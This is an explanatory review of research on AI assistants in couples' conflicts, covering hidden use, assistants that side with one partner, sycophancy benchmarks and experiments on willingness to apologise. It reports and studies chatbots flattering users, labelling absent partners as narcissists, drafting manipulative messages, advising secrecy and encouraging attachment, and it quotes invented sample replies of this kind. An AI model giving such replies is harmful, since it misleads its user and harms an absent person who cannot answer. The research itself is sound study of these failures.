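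*ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (Wang and Luppi, 2026) is the fullest study of hidden use. Wang and Luppi collected 131 public items from 2023 to 2026: 55 Reddit posts, 41 videos, and 35 written pieces such as personal essays and newspaper features. They searched for phrases such as "used ChatGPT for apology" and "boyfriend using AI to text me". They started with about 200 Reddit posts and kept those that explicitly described someone using AI to draft, edit or interpret a message between romantic partners, leaving out threads about chatbots as partners. In 62 items, people describe using AI themselves, and in 26, people describe being on the receiving end. The rest are commentary, journalism, advice, satire and promotion.

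Wang and Luppi found what they call a "covert triad", a relationship that looks like one between two people but works as one among three, with only the person using the AI aware of the third. They build on Simmel, who thought that intimacy depends on what two people show only to each other. Both partners can see a couple therapist, and a partner can at least ask about a friend's influence, but an assistant stays hidden unless the person using it discloses it or gets caught.

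Like the earlier test for a third party, this definition excludes an assistant that only corrects spelling. For Wang and Luppi, the assistant becomes a third when it starts to interpret the partner, assess the situation, or suggest what to say and why. But they don't require it to strengthen one person against the other. A man who secretly gets help with a sincere apology is in a covert triad, though nobody has joined him against his wife. An assistant can therefore create either problem, secrecy or a coalition, without the other.

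People in these accounts mostly delegate the wording to the assistant. Wang and Luppi distinguish "feeling labor", the inner work of having an emotion, from "articulation labor", the work of putting it into words that a partner can take in. One Reddit user felt sorry but couldn't say so without sounding defensive. Others asked the assistant whether their drafts sounded cold. Defenders of the practice compared it to choosing a greeting card.

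To choose words that a particular partner will accept, an AI assistant has to guess how that partner will react. This makes it an interpreter as well as a ghostwriter, unlike a greeting card, which includes no view of the recipient. The exchange can also affect the sender. One user couldn't tell anger from hurt until ChatGPT replied with a question, so the assistant helped settle what the feeling was before the partner heard about it.

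Many users also paste in a partner's ambiguous text and ask what it means, which gives the assistant at least some of the partner's own words. *AI Chatbots Hit The Dating Scene, Becoming The Lovelorn’s Modern-day Cyrano* (2026), an Associated Press story in Deccan Chronicle, reports that drafting messages and interpreting the replies are the most common uses of AI among people looking for a partner. In one essay that Wang and Luppi cite, a woman uploaded the entire chat history of her relationship, and the assistant told her that her boyfriend was the better communicator. A single text gives the assistant much less information. Faisal reports that OpenAI staff reviewing ChatGPT's relationship advice warned that it could start analysing before it had enough context.

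The absent person has usually not agreed to the assistant's involvement. In another study that Wang and Luppi cite, someone hesitated to paste in a partner's messages because "it's also their texts".

Most partners who found out about the AI use reacted badly. One woman learned that her husband had used ChatGPT for every card he had given her and for months of apologies. The most popular reply to her post objected more to the lying than to the software. Another woman was annoyed at first, but after some difficult conversations with her husband, she decided that his effort showed he cared. Reactions like hers were rare in the collection.

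None of this shows how common covert triads are. Wang and Luppi chose varied and informative cases to develop a theory, and they acknowledge that their search terms probably favoured hidden and disputed use. Couples who use an assistant openly and get on well have little reason to post about it. Some covert use is also missing, because a partner who never finds out about it can't post. The study is good evidence that covert triads exist and that people justify or resent them in the ways it describes. Estimating how many there are would require a survey of both members of randomly chosen couples.

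### When both people know

Wang and Luppi also found couples who used AI openly with each other. One woman and her boyfriend kept having the same argument about chores, so they turned on ChatGPT's voice mode and asked it to "translate" each of them to the other. She wrote that it helped because neither of them had to be the bad guy. Faisal describes a couple in their forties from the Times report who use ChatGPT to mediate their more heated arguments because talking through it slows them down. In both cases, the assistant's role is close to that of Simmel's mediator.

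When one partner quotes the assistant as an authority, its involvement is just as visible, but the effect is very different. Wang and Luppi cite a man who felt "ambushed with the thoughts and opinions of a robot" when his girlfriend brought ChatGPT's advice into their arguments. He heard its conclusions but not what she had told it, so he couldn't correct her account or add what she had left out. If Ana quoted the assistant to Ben, he would be arguing with an opinion based on an account of the fortnight that left out her sister's stay.

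The other partner could also consult an assistant. Wang and Luppi mention research in which couples did this until one partner announced, "my AI says you've been a bad boyfriend". Each partner then has support from an assistant that has only their side of the story, and the two assistants don't share information.

### A third actor in therapy

Couples also bring the assistant's opinions to their therapists. Hertlein, a therapist, gives an example in *The Third Actor in the Room*. Hertlein had been seeing a man called Robert and his wife for two years, and was preparing to raise the possibility that he had bipolar disorder. Robert came in alone to talk about the couple's latest fight. After summarising it, he said he knew he didn't have bipolar disorder because he had asked ChatGPT and it had told him so.

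Other clients of Hertlein's have argued with their partners over advice a chatbot gave one of them the night before. One man announced that he had recorded a whole fight with his wife and that AI had found her in the wrong. He then sent Hertlein the recording, despite being told not to.

Hertlein makes clear that a chatbot is not a person, but calls AI a "third actor" in the therapeutic system because it influences everyone else involved. A client asks why they feel a certain way, gets an explanation, feels understood and asks for more. Each round polishes the interpretation the client started with. By the time the client sees a therapist, they have worked out part of the story with the AI. Hertlein therefore advises therapists to ask what the client typed, how the AI responded, and what happened between the people involved after the client closed the app.

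Hertlein thinks a client might use AI to organise their thoughts before a difficult conversation and come to it better prepared. The Next Web quotes a husband who described a similar experience. ChatGPT helped him understand how he and his wife might have misread each other, though he credited therapy with teaching him to use it for more than validation. Hertlein worries about clients who spend hours perfecting a case against a partner and never check it with that partner.

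These are clinical observations of people who had already sought therapy, and Hertlein considers such episodes "all too common" but doesn't count them. Hertlein also doesn't say what Robert typed. He may have asked a neutral question about his symptoms or asked for arguments against a diagnosis he expected. Hertlein responded by asking both Robert and his wife, before each session, which AI tools they had been using. This ends the secrecy, but the assistant still doesn't have the wife's account.

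### Devices and monitors

Much less is known about assistants shared by a whole household. Pew found that 35% of American adults have a smart speaker, but that figure does not measure what families ask their speakers. In one evening, a kitchen speaker could be Ana's private adviser when she asks it about Ben while he is out, and perhaps their mediator when they both talk to it over dinner.

If an AI monitors a child's phone, a parent could get its account of a message before the child has had a chance to explain it. In the YouGov survey, 46% of parents said they would definitely or probably let AI monitor their child's phone and messages and alert them to problems. The share was 71% among parents who use AI at least daily and 17% among those who never use it. These figures measure willingness, and the share of parents who already do this may be far lower.

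Adults can monitor each other too, as Hertlein's client did when he recorded his wife. The recording contained her actual words, whereas Ana's assistant had nothing directly from Ben. But the client alone decided which fight to record and what to ask about it.

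## Which assistant behaviours form a coalition with one person against another?

An assistant can hold any of these positions without taking a side. A private adviser does Ben no harm by helping Ana work out what to ask him, but a shared mediator harms him if it keeps agreeing with her. Seven behaviours can turn an assistant into one person's ally against another. For each, there is a similar reply that supports the user without siding against the other person. In these invented examples, the user is Ana.

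| Behaviour | Reply that forms a coalition | Nearby reply that supports Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Giving a verdict on a one-sided account | "You're right and Ben is wrong." | "I can see why you expected him to ask. I've only heard your side of the rest." |
| Diagnosing the absent party | "This is classic narcissism." | "What did he do, and has it happened before?" |
| Reading hidden motives into a message | "'We'll talk later' means he has already decided." | "It could mean several things. You could ask him when he'd like to talk." |
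| Drafting a message to win | "After all I do for your family, you owe me a say." | "I was hurt that you said yes before asking me. Can we talk tonight?" |
| Leaving out the absent party's view | "Put your own needs first. Here are four ways to set a boundary." | "What do you think that phone call was like for him?" |
| Presenting itself as the one who understands | "I get you in a way Ben doesn't." | "That sounds like a lonely evening. Is there a friend you could ring?" |
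| Advising concealment | "There's no need for Ben to know you asked me." | "You could show him this conversation if you think it would help." |

### Verdicts, diagnoses and hidden motives

If the assistant sides with Ana, they form Simmel's majority of two against one, even though the assistant has no information about her sister's visit.

An assistant can hold back a verdict and still help. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark for advice, includes a user who has fought with their partner every day for six months, has two children, and asks whether to try couples therapy or separate. A reply such as "only you can decide" fails the benchmark because the user asked for help deciding. A good reply compares the two options by considering whether the fights follow a pattern the couple could change, whether there is abuse or contempt, whether both partners would take part in therapy,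 and how each choice would affect the children. None of this requires ruling on who started the fights. Similarly, an assistant could tell Ana that many couples expect to consult each other about a ten-day guest, and ask whether she and Ben have always done this. The same standard would then apply to her sister and his mother.

Calling Ben a narcissist shifts the quarrel from the phone call to his character, which is harder to apologise for. An accusation of "gaslighting" (manipulating someone into doubting their own memory or judgement) is even harder to answer, because if Ben remembers the call differently, his disagreement counts as further evidence against him.

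Users often supply the label for the other person themselves. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for social sycophancy, or excessive affirmation of a user's actions, perspective or self-image, tested how 11 models respond to unsupported assumptions. Given 3,777 statements from an advice forum, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me", the models left the assumption unchallenged 86% of the time on average. When one user mentioned having "a psycho girlfriend", Qwen replied that she might be showing "concerning behaviors". GPT-5 suggested looking at specific behaviour instead of labels and asked what had been happening. This was a good reply but unusual for GPT-5, which left about 95% of the assumptions unchallenged, more than any other model tested.

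An assistant can also make the opposite mistake and side with the absent party. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a safety test for conversations about mental health, includes an example in which a user says their partner reads their messages. The reply suggests that the problem may be more how the user is experiencing the relationship than anything the partner does. If Ana said this about Ben, the assistant would have no more basis to doubt her than to diagnose him. It could ask what he had read and whether she felt safe.

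When an assistant reads a hidden motive into a message, it answers for the person who sent it. Suppose Ben texts "We'll talk later" and Ana asks the assistant what he means. Ben could tell her in a few seconds. If the assistant says he is stalling, she has an answer that Ben doesn't know about and can't correct. Offering several possible explanations would do less damage, because she would still need to ask him which was right.

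Judgements like these occur in real conversations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Claude to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgements, or lead the user to hand over important personal actions, and graded this "disempowerment potential" from none to severe.

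In conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, those beliefs were most often about what another person was thinking or feeling. The distortion usually came from Claude validating what the user already believed, and less often from outright diagnoses such as "he is clearly a narcissist". The potential to distort value judgements came most often from Claude judging someone's character. In one group of severe cases, Claude called users' partners "manipulative", "narcissistic" or "gaslighting", and told users "you must leave" or "block them". These users repeatedly asked questions such as "am I wrong" and "does he love me", in conversations of 15 to more than 200 exchanges.

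Severe cases were rare. Anthropic's summary of the study reported severe potential to distort value judgements in about 1 in 2,100 conversations. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, the highest share of any subject. These figures measure potential, not how often judgements were mistaken. Some of the partners Claude called abusive probably were abusive, and the researchers had no way to check which.

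### Messages written to win, and secrets

When an assistant drafts a message from Ana to Ben, its words reach him directly, whereas he may never see its verdict on their disagreement. If the assistant writes the message to win, Ben has to answer an argument that anticipates his objections. The assistant can support Ana without doing this by drafting a message that states what she feels and asks a question Ben could answer either way.

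Sharma and colleagues found that Claude most often took over users' actions by writing complete scripts, and that personal relationships were the most common subject. In one group of conversations, Claude wrote ready-to-send romantic messages, emojis included, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, and advised users to wait three or four hours before sending them. Some of its advice included manipulation tactics.

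The researchers also found about 50 instances in which users had sent love interests, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many users regretted sending them and made comments such as "it wasn't me" and "you made me do stupid things". The true number is probably higher, because a user who regrets a message has little reason to come back and tell the assistant.

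An assistant that advises someone to hide things from the other person protects a coalition that already exists, much as denial protects Haley's perverse triangle. Ana may still choose to keep a conversation private, and an assistant that never raises the subject hasn't advised her to hide anything. Sometimes an assistant should advise secrecy, for example when someone is planning to leave a violent partner.

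Concealment is also the least studied of the seven behaviours. The main benchmarks for social sycophancy test how a model judges, comforts or challenges its user, but do not report how often it recommends keeping a secret.

### Leaving the other person out

A reply can favour Ana without criticising Ben. If it gives her four ways to set a boundary and never mentions him, she may have a plan for dealing with Ben but no idea why he agreed to the visit. Omissions are hard for a user to notice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on people that used one model set up to endorse users' actions and another set up to oppose them. The endorsing model was significantly less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their perspective.

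An assistant that raises Ben's view also risks inventing it. "He was probably embarrassed to refuse her" is a guess about his motives, even if a kind one. The assistant can avoid this by asking Ana what the call was like for Ben, since she knows him far better than it does.

When an assistant presents itself as the one who understands, it mainly changes its own relationship with the user. If it tells Ana "I get you in a way Ben doesn't", it expresses sympathy by comparing Ben unfavourably with itself, which gives her a reason to bring the next quarrel to the assistant first.

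*YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026) studies chatbot replies quoted in lawsuits. ChatGPT told one adult user "I care about you and your well-being", and a reply quoted in a case about a minor expressed gratitude for being his only confidant. These cases are tragic and unusual, so they reveal little about everyday conversations. Anthropic found that users showed severe attachment in about 1 in 1,200 of the December conversations, but that figure doesn't show how often Claude encouraged the attachment.

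### The same quarrel, told twice

On the train, Ana writes that Ben's mother is coming for ten days, that he said yes without asking her, and that he always puts his mother first. An assistant that takes her side might reply:

> "You're not overreacting. Ben made a decision about your home without you, and a partner who respected you wouldn't do that. Tell him the visit is off until you've agreed to it."

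That evening, Ben opens the same assistant on his own phone. He writes that his mother wants to visit and Ana is furious, although he made no fuss when her sister stayed for a week in the autumn. He leaves out that he had agreed the dates before telling Ana. The assistant might now reply:

> "You've done nothing wrong by welcoming your mother. Ana is holding your family to a standard she doesn't apply to her own. Tell her the visit is going ahead."

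Each reply looks reasonable given the account that prompted it, but the assistant has advised one partner to cancel the visit and the other to insist on it. If Ana and Ben then argue, each can cite the same assistant as an outsider who agrees with them.

A friend who privately told both Ana and Ben they were right would find this hard to keep up, having to remember two stories and hope that Ana and Ben never compared them. Cheng and colleagues point out in *ELEPHANT* that a friend may also consider how the advice affects everyone involved, whereas a model is outside the social ties that hold a human confidant to account. A model can form a coalition with Ana against Ben in one conversation and with Ben against Ana in another without deliberate deception, because neither conversation contains the other and nothing in either reveals the contradiction.

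An assistant could support both of them without doing this. It might tell Ana:

> "Hearing about a ten-day visit after it was settled would bother a lot of people. I can't tell from here whether Ben usually puts his mother first. How did you two decide the last time someone's family came to stay?"

And it might tell Ben:

> "It's hard to refuse a parent on the phone. Did you talk to Ana before you said yes? If not, that may bother her more than the visit does, and you could ask her whether it does."

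Both questions are likely to bring out the fact the person omitted. The assistant could then hold Ana and Ben to the same standard in both conversations. Each should ask the other before inviting family to stay. It would tell Ben that he should have asked Ana before inviting his mother, and it would tell Ana the same about her sister if she hadn't asked him.

Researchers look for double siding with a perspective-swap test. They give a model the same conflict as told by each side and check whether it sides with whoever is speaking. If the only possible verdicts are "in the wrong" and "not in the wrong", there are four possible results:

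| Verdict on Ana, when she asks | Verdict on Ben, when he asks | What the model has done |
|---|---|---|
| Not in the wrong | In the wrong | Sided with Ana both times |
| In the wrong | Not in the wrong | Sided with Ben both times |
| Not in the wrong | Not in the wrong | Sided with whoever was speaking |
| In the wrong | In the wrong | Sided against whoever was speaking |

The test measures consistency. A model that backed Ana both times would pass, even if Ben had the better case.

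### How often models side with both people

ELEPHANT includes the best-known perspective-swap test. It uses posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users judge whether they were at fault. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts whose writers had been judged "Not the Asshole" and had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the other person's side. They then asked each model for a one-word verdict on both versions. The score is the share of pairs in which the model clears the narrator of both versions.

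On average, the 11 models cleared both people in 48% of pairs. Rates ranged from 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for a small Llama model.

Those tests date from 2025. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) ran the same test on newer models with 1,000 of the pairs. They reached each model both through the programming interface for developers, which most researchers use, and through the website that ordinary users see.

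| Company | Earlier model in *ELEPHANT* | Newer model, developer access | Newer model, consumer website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash: 15% | Gemini 3 Flash: 11% | 21% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.7: 15% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 22% | 38% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 22% | ChatGPT-5.3: 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3: 65% | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: 82% | 43% |

With developer access, the newer models show no general improvement on the earlier ones. The consumer websites matter more for Ana and Ben, and on those all four models cleared both people in at least a fifth of pairs. Three did so about twice as often as with developer access, and DeepSeek about half as often. Companies add their own instructions and other features to their websites, but Klem and Peters couldn't tell which of these caused the differences. The results also date quickly. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT-5.3 as its default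 model during data collection.

A one-word verdict is an unnatural reply because the assistant can't ask a question or mention that it has heard only one side. When the models in ELEPHANT could write freely, they accepted both people's framing of the conflict in 76% of pairs and offered emotional validation to both in 60%. The second figure is less worrying because an assistant can validate both people's feelings without contradicting itself or siding against either of them. For example, it can tell Ana that it hurts to be left out and tell Ben that it is hard to refuse a parent.

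In a prevalence study that later appeared in Science, Cheng, Lee and colleagues gave 11 models three sets of material. On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's actions nearly 50 percentage points more often than human advisers, who did so 39% of the time. On more than 6,000 statements that mentioned potentially harmful actions, such as deceiving someone or damaging a relationship, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time. The third set, which is closest to Ana's situation, contained 2,000 Reddit posts that human readers had given the verdict "You're the Asshole". The models cleared the poster in 51% of them.

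How someone tells a story can also change a verdict without making it more favourable to the teller. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) altered 2,939 scenarios in 11 ways and found that changing the narrative point of view could change the verdict, even when the conflict stayed the same. In one scenario, a narrator questions a girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, since caffeine has made her anxious before. The alterations changed the verdict 26 times, and 24 of those changes were from clearing the narrator to blaming them. Some inconsistency between Ana's conversation and Ben's could therefore come from unstable judgement rather than a pull towards the user.

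### How often it happens in real conversations

Ana would describe her quarrel to an assistant over several messages, adding details, objecting to the first reply and asking again, rather than in one tidy Reddit post. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy in conversations of this kind. It sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 from different users. A program found 37,657 in which someone wanted guidance on what to do in their personal life, and about 12% of these, or roughly 4,500, concerned relationships.

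Claude behaved sycophantically in 25% of the relationship conversations, compared with 9% of all guidance conversations. Anthropic describes two common patterns. In one, Claude agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. In the other, it helped users, at their request, read romantic interest into ordinary friendly behaviour. The assistant still speaks for someone it has never heard from in the second pattern, even though it isn't hostile to them. A colleague who was only being polite may then have to turn down an advance that the assistant encouraged.

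The 25% figure measures sycophancy, not coalitions. Anthropic's grader assessed whether Claude pushed back, held its position under challenge, kept its praise in proportion and spoke frankly. Excessive praise for a user's apology could count as sycophancy even if Claude did not side with the user against another person.

Claude was sycophantic in 18% of guidance conversations where users pushed back on what it had told them, compared with 9% of those without pushback. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Anthropic thinks that pushback and a one-sided story together make it harder for Claude to stay neutral.

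But pushback can explain only a small part of the gap between relationships and other subjects. If it had the same effect in every subject, the 21% of relationship conversations that include pushback would lead to a sycophancy rate of about 11%, well below the actual 25%. The user's one-sided account may matter more, as it is present from the first message whether or not the user ever objects.

Even mild pressure may make an assistant side more with the user. Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Sweet Talkers*, gave GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash 2,400 requests for romantic advice and followed each reply with "Are you sure?" The question adds no information, but both models' second replies were more likely to accept the user's premises and support the user's position. GPT-5 Mini shifted much more than Gemini 3 Flash. Choi and colleagues also reversed the stance of their prompts but kept the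 same speaker, so their study doesn't show what either model would have told the partner.

Comparing the 25% rate with the 8% from the December study can't show whether Claude got better or worse between December and the spring. The 25% is the share of relationship guidance conversations with sycophancy, and the 8% is the share of all relationship and lifestyle conversations with at least moderate disempowerment potential.

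### Reddit votes and automatic graders

Reddit votes give researchers thousands of human judgements on real quarrels, but voters, like the assistant, have only the poster's account. If someone tells a story in their own favour and readers still blame them, the verdict is fairly convincing. A "Not the Asshole" verdict is weaker evidence, because the absent party might have changed readers' minds. The test behind the 51% figure uses verdicts against the poster, while the perspective-swap test in ELEPHANT starts from "Not the Asshole" verdicts.

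The perspective-swap test depends less on whether the voters were right, since it checks only whether the model contradicts itself, but it needs two accounts of the same conflict. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Alexis Wang, 2026), a five-week course project, found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. A model that tells both people they were not at fault may therefore be responding to two different stories. When Wang kept only the faithful rewrites, the measured rate fell by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial.

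Real quarrels have this problem too. Ana leaves out her sister and Ben leaves out that he didn't ask, so a model could honestly find each of them blameless based on what it was told. Assistants may therefore sometimes side with both people because the accounts are incomplete, and even an assistant that never flattered anyone could do this if it gave verdicts after hearing only one side.

The two-way test also leaves out a third verdict, that nobody behaved badly. Reddit users abbreviate this as NAH, and GPT-5 used the abbreviation in one of the free-form replies that Cheng and colleagues quote. A model that would give this verdict on Ana and Ben has to clear both of them on a two-way test, and the test scores that as sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues reduce the problem by choosing conflicts in which the voters clearly picked a side. They also acknowledge that Reddit largely reflects Western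 and American norms, and families elsewhere may have different views about whether a son needs permission to invite his mother.

One-word verdicts need no interpretation, but researchers usually have another model grade longer replies, and it may label more of them sycophantic than people would. Klem and Peters had two people and GPT-4o grade the same 100 replies using the instructions from *ELEPHANT*. GPT-4o marked 53% of the replies as accepting the user's framing, while the two people marked 31% and 36%. Cheng and colleagues had found much better agreement in their own check, where GPT-4o matched the majority of three expert graders at least 83% of the time. Those experts had discussed their disagreements in a pilot round, which may have given them a clearer standard. Even so, the finding that models leave 86% of unsupported assumptions unchallenged relies on this kind of grading, and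 the figure could be too high.

A different grader can introduce different errors. Choi and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash also tended to overcount replies that accepted the user's framing, while GPT-5 Mini's grades matched human grades more closely on its own replies than on Gemini's.

Anthropic used Claude to grade Claude in both studies. In the December study, more than 95% of the grades were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. That is a loose check on the 8% figure, which depends on the line between two neighbouring levels, mild and moderate. For the later study, Anthropic checked a small number of grades by hand and warns that its grader may have put some conversations in the wrong category.

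Better graders would fix only some of this. A grader that reads Ana's conversation can check whether the assistant called Ben selfish on thin evidence, but not whether he is selfish, because it has the same one-sided account as the assistant.

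## What happens to the relationship when an assistant takes a side?

People who hear an assistant take their side feel surer that they were right and less inclined to make amends than people who hear it disagree. This is the best-established effect, but the experiments behind it questioned only the person using the assistant, right after they used it. The later effect on a relationship like Ana and Ben's is much less certain. Siding with Ana could damage it in several ways, some far better supported by evidence than others.

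| What might happen if the assistant sides with Ana | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| She becomes surer that she is right | Randomised experiments |
| She becomes less willing to apologise or change | Randomised experiments, but on intentions only |
| She thinks worse of Ben | Studies of human confidants, though an experiment with an AI found no increase in blame |
| She talks to Ben less | Indirect signs from experiments, plus personal accounts |
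| Ben feels outnumbered when she quotes it | Interviews with people whose marriages were ending |
| Ben finds the conversation and feels betrayed | Press reports and personal accounts |
| Ben gets an assistant of his own, and both dig in | Anecdotes |

### Surer of being right

Cheng and colleagues tested the first two effects in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. An early version of the paper covered two of the experiments, and the version in Science added the third and kept the original figures.

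In two of the experiments, participants read about one of four conflicts adapted from Reddit posts and imagined that they had written the post. The conflicts covered subjects such as household responsibilities and extended family. In all four, Reddit voters had blamed the writer, but OpenAI's GPT-4o had judged the writer not at fault. Some participants then read a reply that took the writer's side, and others read one that agreed with the voters.

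Participants wrote a message to the other person in the conflict and rated their own behaviour from 1 (wrong) to 7 (right). They also rated, from 1 to 7, whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves so that it wouldn't happen again. Repair intention, or willingness to make amends, is the average of these three ratings.

In the remaining experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own, such as a time they had excluded someone, and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers instructed the model to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. Participants then completed the same ratings.

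| Experiment | Participants | Rise in feeling right | Fall in repair intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with replies in a warm or a machine-like style | 804 | 2.04 points (62%) | 1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, with replies labelled as human or AI | 801 | 1.53 points (43%) | 1.03 points (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 1.04 points (25%) | 0.49 points (10%) |

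The percentages compare average ratings, so the first row doesn't mean that 62% more people thought they were right. They also depend on where the scale starts. On a scale from 0 to 6, the same 2.04-point increase would have been almost 90%.

The published figures imply that, in the live chat, people whose behaviour the model condemned rated themselves at about 4.2, close to the midpoint of 4, while people it defended rated themselves at about 5.2. Average repair intention was about 4.9 in the condemned group and 4.4 in the defended group, so even people told they had done nothing wrong leaned slightly towards making amends.

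The messages participants wrote are closer to actual behaviour. Among people who received the critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received the supportive one. But participants didn't have to send the message or deal with the answer.

These experiments also help answer whether sympathy counts for less when it comes from a program, which the research on human confidants left open. An AI wrote all the replies, but Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the supposed human more, but neither the label nor the warm style made a significant difference to how much the reply changed their judgement. Ana could therefore have a low opinion of chatbots and still come away surer that Ben was in the wrong about the visit.

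A warning might not help much. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a model that always took their side. Some saw a banner above the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and others saw the same warning with a note that this had harmed people's relationships. Both banners made people trust the chatbot less, but neither had a detectable effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. The study can't rule out that the banners made people feel slightly less right, by a little more than the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to count as meaningful. Because every participant talked to a model that took their side, the study also can't confirm the original finding that taking a side changes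 people's minds.

### Compared with what?

The comparison model in the live chat told participants that they had behaved badly, so the gap of 1.04 points combines the effect of hearing "you were right" with the effect of hearing "you were wrong". If the criticism caused most of the gap, an assistant that sides with its user does less harm than the percentages suggest. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

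The critical reply at least matched the Reddit voters' view in the imagined conflicts, but nobody had established who was at fault in the real ones, and the critical model's replies blamed every participant. A participant who had done nothing wrong would have been justified in feeling surer after the supportive chat, and in not wanting to apologise. Wanting to repair the relationship is a good outcome only when the person has something to repair. If Ben had threatened Ana, it would be worrying if she said she should change aspects of herself so that it wouldn't happen again.

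Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, included a neutral model, using a second pass through GPT-4o to remove any validating language from its replies. In one of their studies, 1,099 people discussed conflicts with either this model or one that took their side. After a single conversation, those who had used the siding model did not blame the other person more than those who had used the neutral one, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective.

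This is the most important evidence against the idea that an assistant turns its user against the absent party. Lemay and colleagues did find such an effect with human confidants. This evidence doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues, who asked people how right their own behaviour was, not how wrong the other person's was. Ana could decide that she has nothing to apologise for without thinking any less of Ben.

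But the result weakens one explanation for why people become less willing to make amends. Cheng and colleagues suggested, based on an exploratory analysis, that replies that take the user's side mention the other person less and so focus users on themselves. If so, users of the siding model should have become worse at taking the other person's perspective, at least compared with users of the neutral model, but the result didn't show this. People may be able to supply the missing perspective themselves, or the effect may have been too small to detect after one conversation.

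All the experiments on repair also measured only intentions, and people may later do otherwise, whether they refused to apologise or promised to. The researchers asked only one person in each conflict, once, sometimes long after it happened, and chose fairly low-stakes conflicts to avoid distressing people. They did not ask the other person whether an apology ever came, or whether it helped.

### Three weeks of agreement

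Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a longer, three-week study with 1,364 people. Participants in three groups had 12 conversations each with a model that took their side, stayed neutral or challenged them, depending on the group. A fourth group had no conversations. The conversations were about situations in which participants had done, or were thinking of doing, something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone.

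People who used the siding model rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one. The difference is statistically significant but small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one from the neutral group would be more satisfied about 56 times out of 100. The siding group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, and didn't feel significantly less understood by the people in their lives.

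Users of the neutral model felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points. For users of the siding model, the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction. If Ana had been in the siding group, Ben might have compared less favourably with the assistant even if he listened to her as well as before.

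An assistant could also leave two people with less to say to each other. In another experiment by the same team, 592 people discussed a personal situation with either the siding or the neutral model, then thought about raising it with someone they would normally confide in. Those who used the siding model expected that making that person understand would take more effort, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough. Both effects were small, but stronger for friends and relatives than for romantic partners.

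This is the closest thing to experimental evidence that taking a side reduces direct conversation, but it measured what people expected, not whether they later had the conversation. The confidant also may not have been the person they had a problem with. Ana might feel no need to call her friend about the visit and still bring it up with Ben that evening.

Bustle's *It's Not You, It's AI* gives an example of the more worrying version. A woman called Claire saw her former boyfriend's conversations with ChatGPT, in which he had presented ordinary friction, such as her wish for more regular calls, as a sign that the relationship was overwhelming him. She says he told it "only" the bad things and tried to work things out with it instead of with her. That would be full triangulation, but this is Claire's account, and her boyfriend blamed the break-up mostly on distance.

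Three weeks is also short, and the models in the study kept no memory of earlier conversations. An assistant with memory could bring up the winter's complaints about Ben in the spring, which might make the coalition last longer, and it could also remember the sister's visit.

### When the other person hears the verdict

*ChatGPT Is Blowing Up Marriages*, a September 2025 article by Harrison Dupré on the news site Futurism, draws on interviews with more than a dozen people who said that chatbots played a key role in ending their marriages or long-term relationships. Several felt "ganged up on" when a partner used a chatbot's replies against them. One man said that when his partner felt bad about something, they would consult ChatGPT, then tell him that he wasn't supportive and explain what a supportive partner would do.

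In a recording that Harrison Dupré obtained, two married women are driving with their young children in the back. The driver describes their problems to ChatGPT's voice mode and asks it to answer as if "a million therapists" were going to weigh in. It replies that most marriage therapists would probably consider her wife's responses unfair and emotionally harmful. The passenger had asked not to fight in front of the children, and ChatGPT calls this "avoidance through boundaries". She tries to interrupt, but it keeps talking. The assistant judged her on the driver's account alone, even though she was sitting in the car.

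Another woman's husband sent her page after page of ChatGPT text disputing what she had told him. She asked him to stop and offered to discuss what he had learned if he put it in his own words. She objected partly because he could produce 30 pages almost instantly and she had no practical way to answer them. A third woman said her ex-husband quoted ChatGPT to their couples counsellor when the counsellor challenged him and refused to go back after that session, so they lost the only third party who had heard both of them.

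Some people are less upset when an assistant sides against them. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told the Financial Times that when his girlfriend broke up with him, she had ChatGPT explain how badly he had behaved. He said it didn't make him feel too bad because he didn't think he had been a rat.

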